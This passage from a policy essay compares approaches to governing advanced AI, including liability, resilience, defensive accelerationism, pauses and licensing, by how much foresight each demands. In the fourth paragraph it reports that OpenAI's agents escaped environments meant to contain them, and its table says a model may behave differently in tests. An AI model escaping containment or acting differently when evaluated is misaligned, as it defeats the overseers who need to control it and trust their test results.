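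Altman and Brockman partly avoid this by saying that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This criterion is much closer to the real danger but much harder to express as a number. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

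### Liability, resilience and defence

A liability rule doesn't require lawmakers to list harms in advance, because a court looks at each one after it happens. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every safety law, but he doesn't think liability is enough. The company still has to foresee harm, and a judge has to decide in hindsight how much it should have foreseen.

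*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues for resilience, meaning that society should get better at absorbing shocks whatever causes them. Its proposals include stronger computer security, reporting of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and government funding for research that would reduce the uncertainty. A hospital that can work for a week without its computers is better off whether the attacker is an AI agent or a person, and nobody has to know which is more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because everyone would then depend on those companies never failing.

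Their case also rests on a forecast that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, so the symmetry argument applies to it too. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI has increased coding activity much more than software releases, as they would expect. But they trusted ordinary security measures to keep AI systems under control, and OpenAI's agents have escaped from environments meant to contain them.

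Someone can reject the forecast that superhuman AI is near and still support the policies proposed in response to it. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay in Asterisk magazine with three people who worked on *AI 2027* and expected superhuman AI within a few years. Despite their strong disagreement about the future, both sides agreed that AI companies should be more transparent, that auditing is useful and that governments should build up the ability to track the industry. They could agree because these policies depend little on which forecast is right.

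Vitalik Buterin's defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, requires more knowledge. He wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. Air filters are an easy case, but others are harder, and von Neumann doubted that anyone could separate useful technologies from harmful ones. Nielsen's example is brain-computer interfaces, which might help people resist a rogue AI but might also create new ways to hurt them. In January 2025 Buterin added that governments could prepare to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, by requiring large AI chips to stop unless international bodies approved them every week. So even this version of accelerationism might need someone to know when to make that cut.

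### When safeguards misfire

Rules on AI have unintended side effects, and the most common prediction is that they will favour companies that are already large. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, says in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei's plan would let the leading labs write the rules and shut out competitors. He adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to go public. China's state-run Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, makes a similar charge, calling the plan an attempt to hold China back with "regulatory monopolies".

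Something like this happened after the European Union began to enforce its data protection law in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied 27,000 websites and found that a week later they used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers. The sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, including Google's, though few supporters of the law had wanted to help Google. Concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year but persisted in advertising.

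Amodei would apply his law only to companies at the frontier, so a start-up could ignore it until it was training very expensive models. That removes most of the burden on small companies but doesn't stop the leading ones from influencing the rules. According to an article in Lawfare, definitions written for today's models may not fit later ones, and legislators should be as humble as Amodei is about a technology that nobody fully understands. An expiry date would help, since someone would have to defend the rule again after seeing its effects.

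Development might also move to companies or countries that don't slow down. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, while Anthropic has held back its general releases. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China can't overtake the United States during a slowdown. Those controls also depend on a forecast of China's response, because it may make better chips. Ludwig von Mises, Hayek's mentor, argued in 1950 that if a government caps the price of milk, it soon has to cap the price of cattle feed, and then much else, to keep milk on sale. A pause that needs export controls, which in turn need inspections of foreign data centres, could likewise lead to more and more controls.

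Advocates of caution can rightly reply that leaving AI alone has unforeseen effects too, so the possibility of side effects can't settle whether to slow down. That possibility does support choosing safeguards that people can drop if they fail. Companies that benefit from a rule will lobby to keep it, so repealing it needs to be easy, not just possible.

### The foresight each policy demands

This table runs from the policy whose makers need the least foresight to the one whose makers need the most.

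| Policy | What its makers must know in advance | How it can fail anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | How courts can trace harm to a company | The company can't pay for a catastrophe |
| Building resilience | The broad kinds of harm to prepare for | There may be no defence against the worst ones |
| Duties triggered by measured capabilities | Which abilities are dangerous, how to measure them and which safeguards are enough | Developers test for the wrong ability, or a model behaves differently in tests |
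| Fixed pause | When the danger begins, how much time researchers need and what rivals will do | Researchers waste the time, or rivals take the lead |
| Licensing by officials | Whether each model will do more good than harm | Officials block a cure or approve a disaster |
| Racing ahead | That the gains from speed exceed the losses for AI as a whole | Nobody has time to correct a mistake |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. A licence that depends on one well-designed test belongs with the triggered duties, and a pause would require less foresight if every country joined it. A permanent ban belongs at the bottom beside racing ahead, because it requires an equally large forecast in the opposite direction. Simply permitting AI development requires much less foresight than racing ahead.

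A policy that needs little foresight can still be a bad one. Liability is at the top of the table, but it would do little about an engineered virus, because the courts might not survive to hear a suit against the company responsible. Triggered duties require more knowledge, but they might stop the virus from being made. A government that fears that kind of harm has a good reason to choose a policy further down the table, provided it can say what it knows about the danger and why the safeguard would work.
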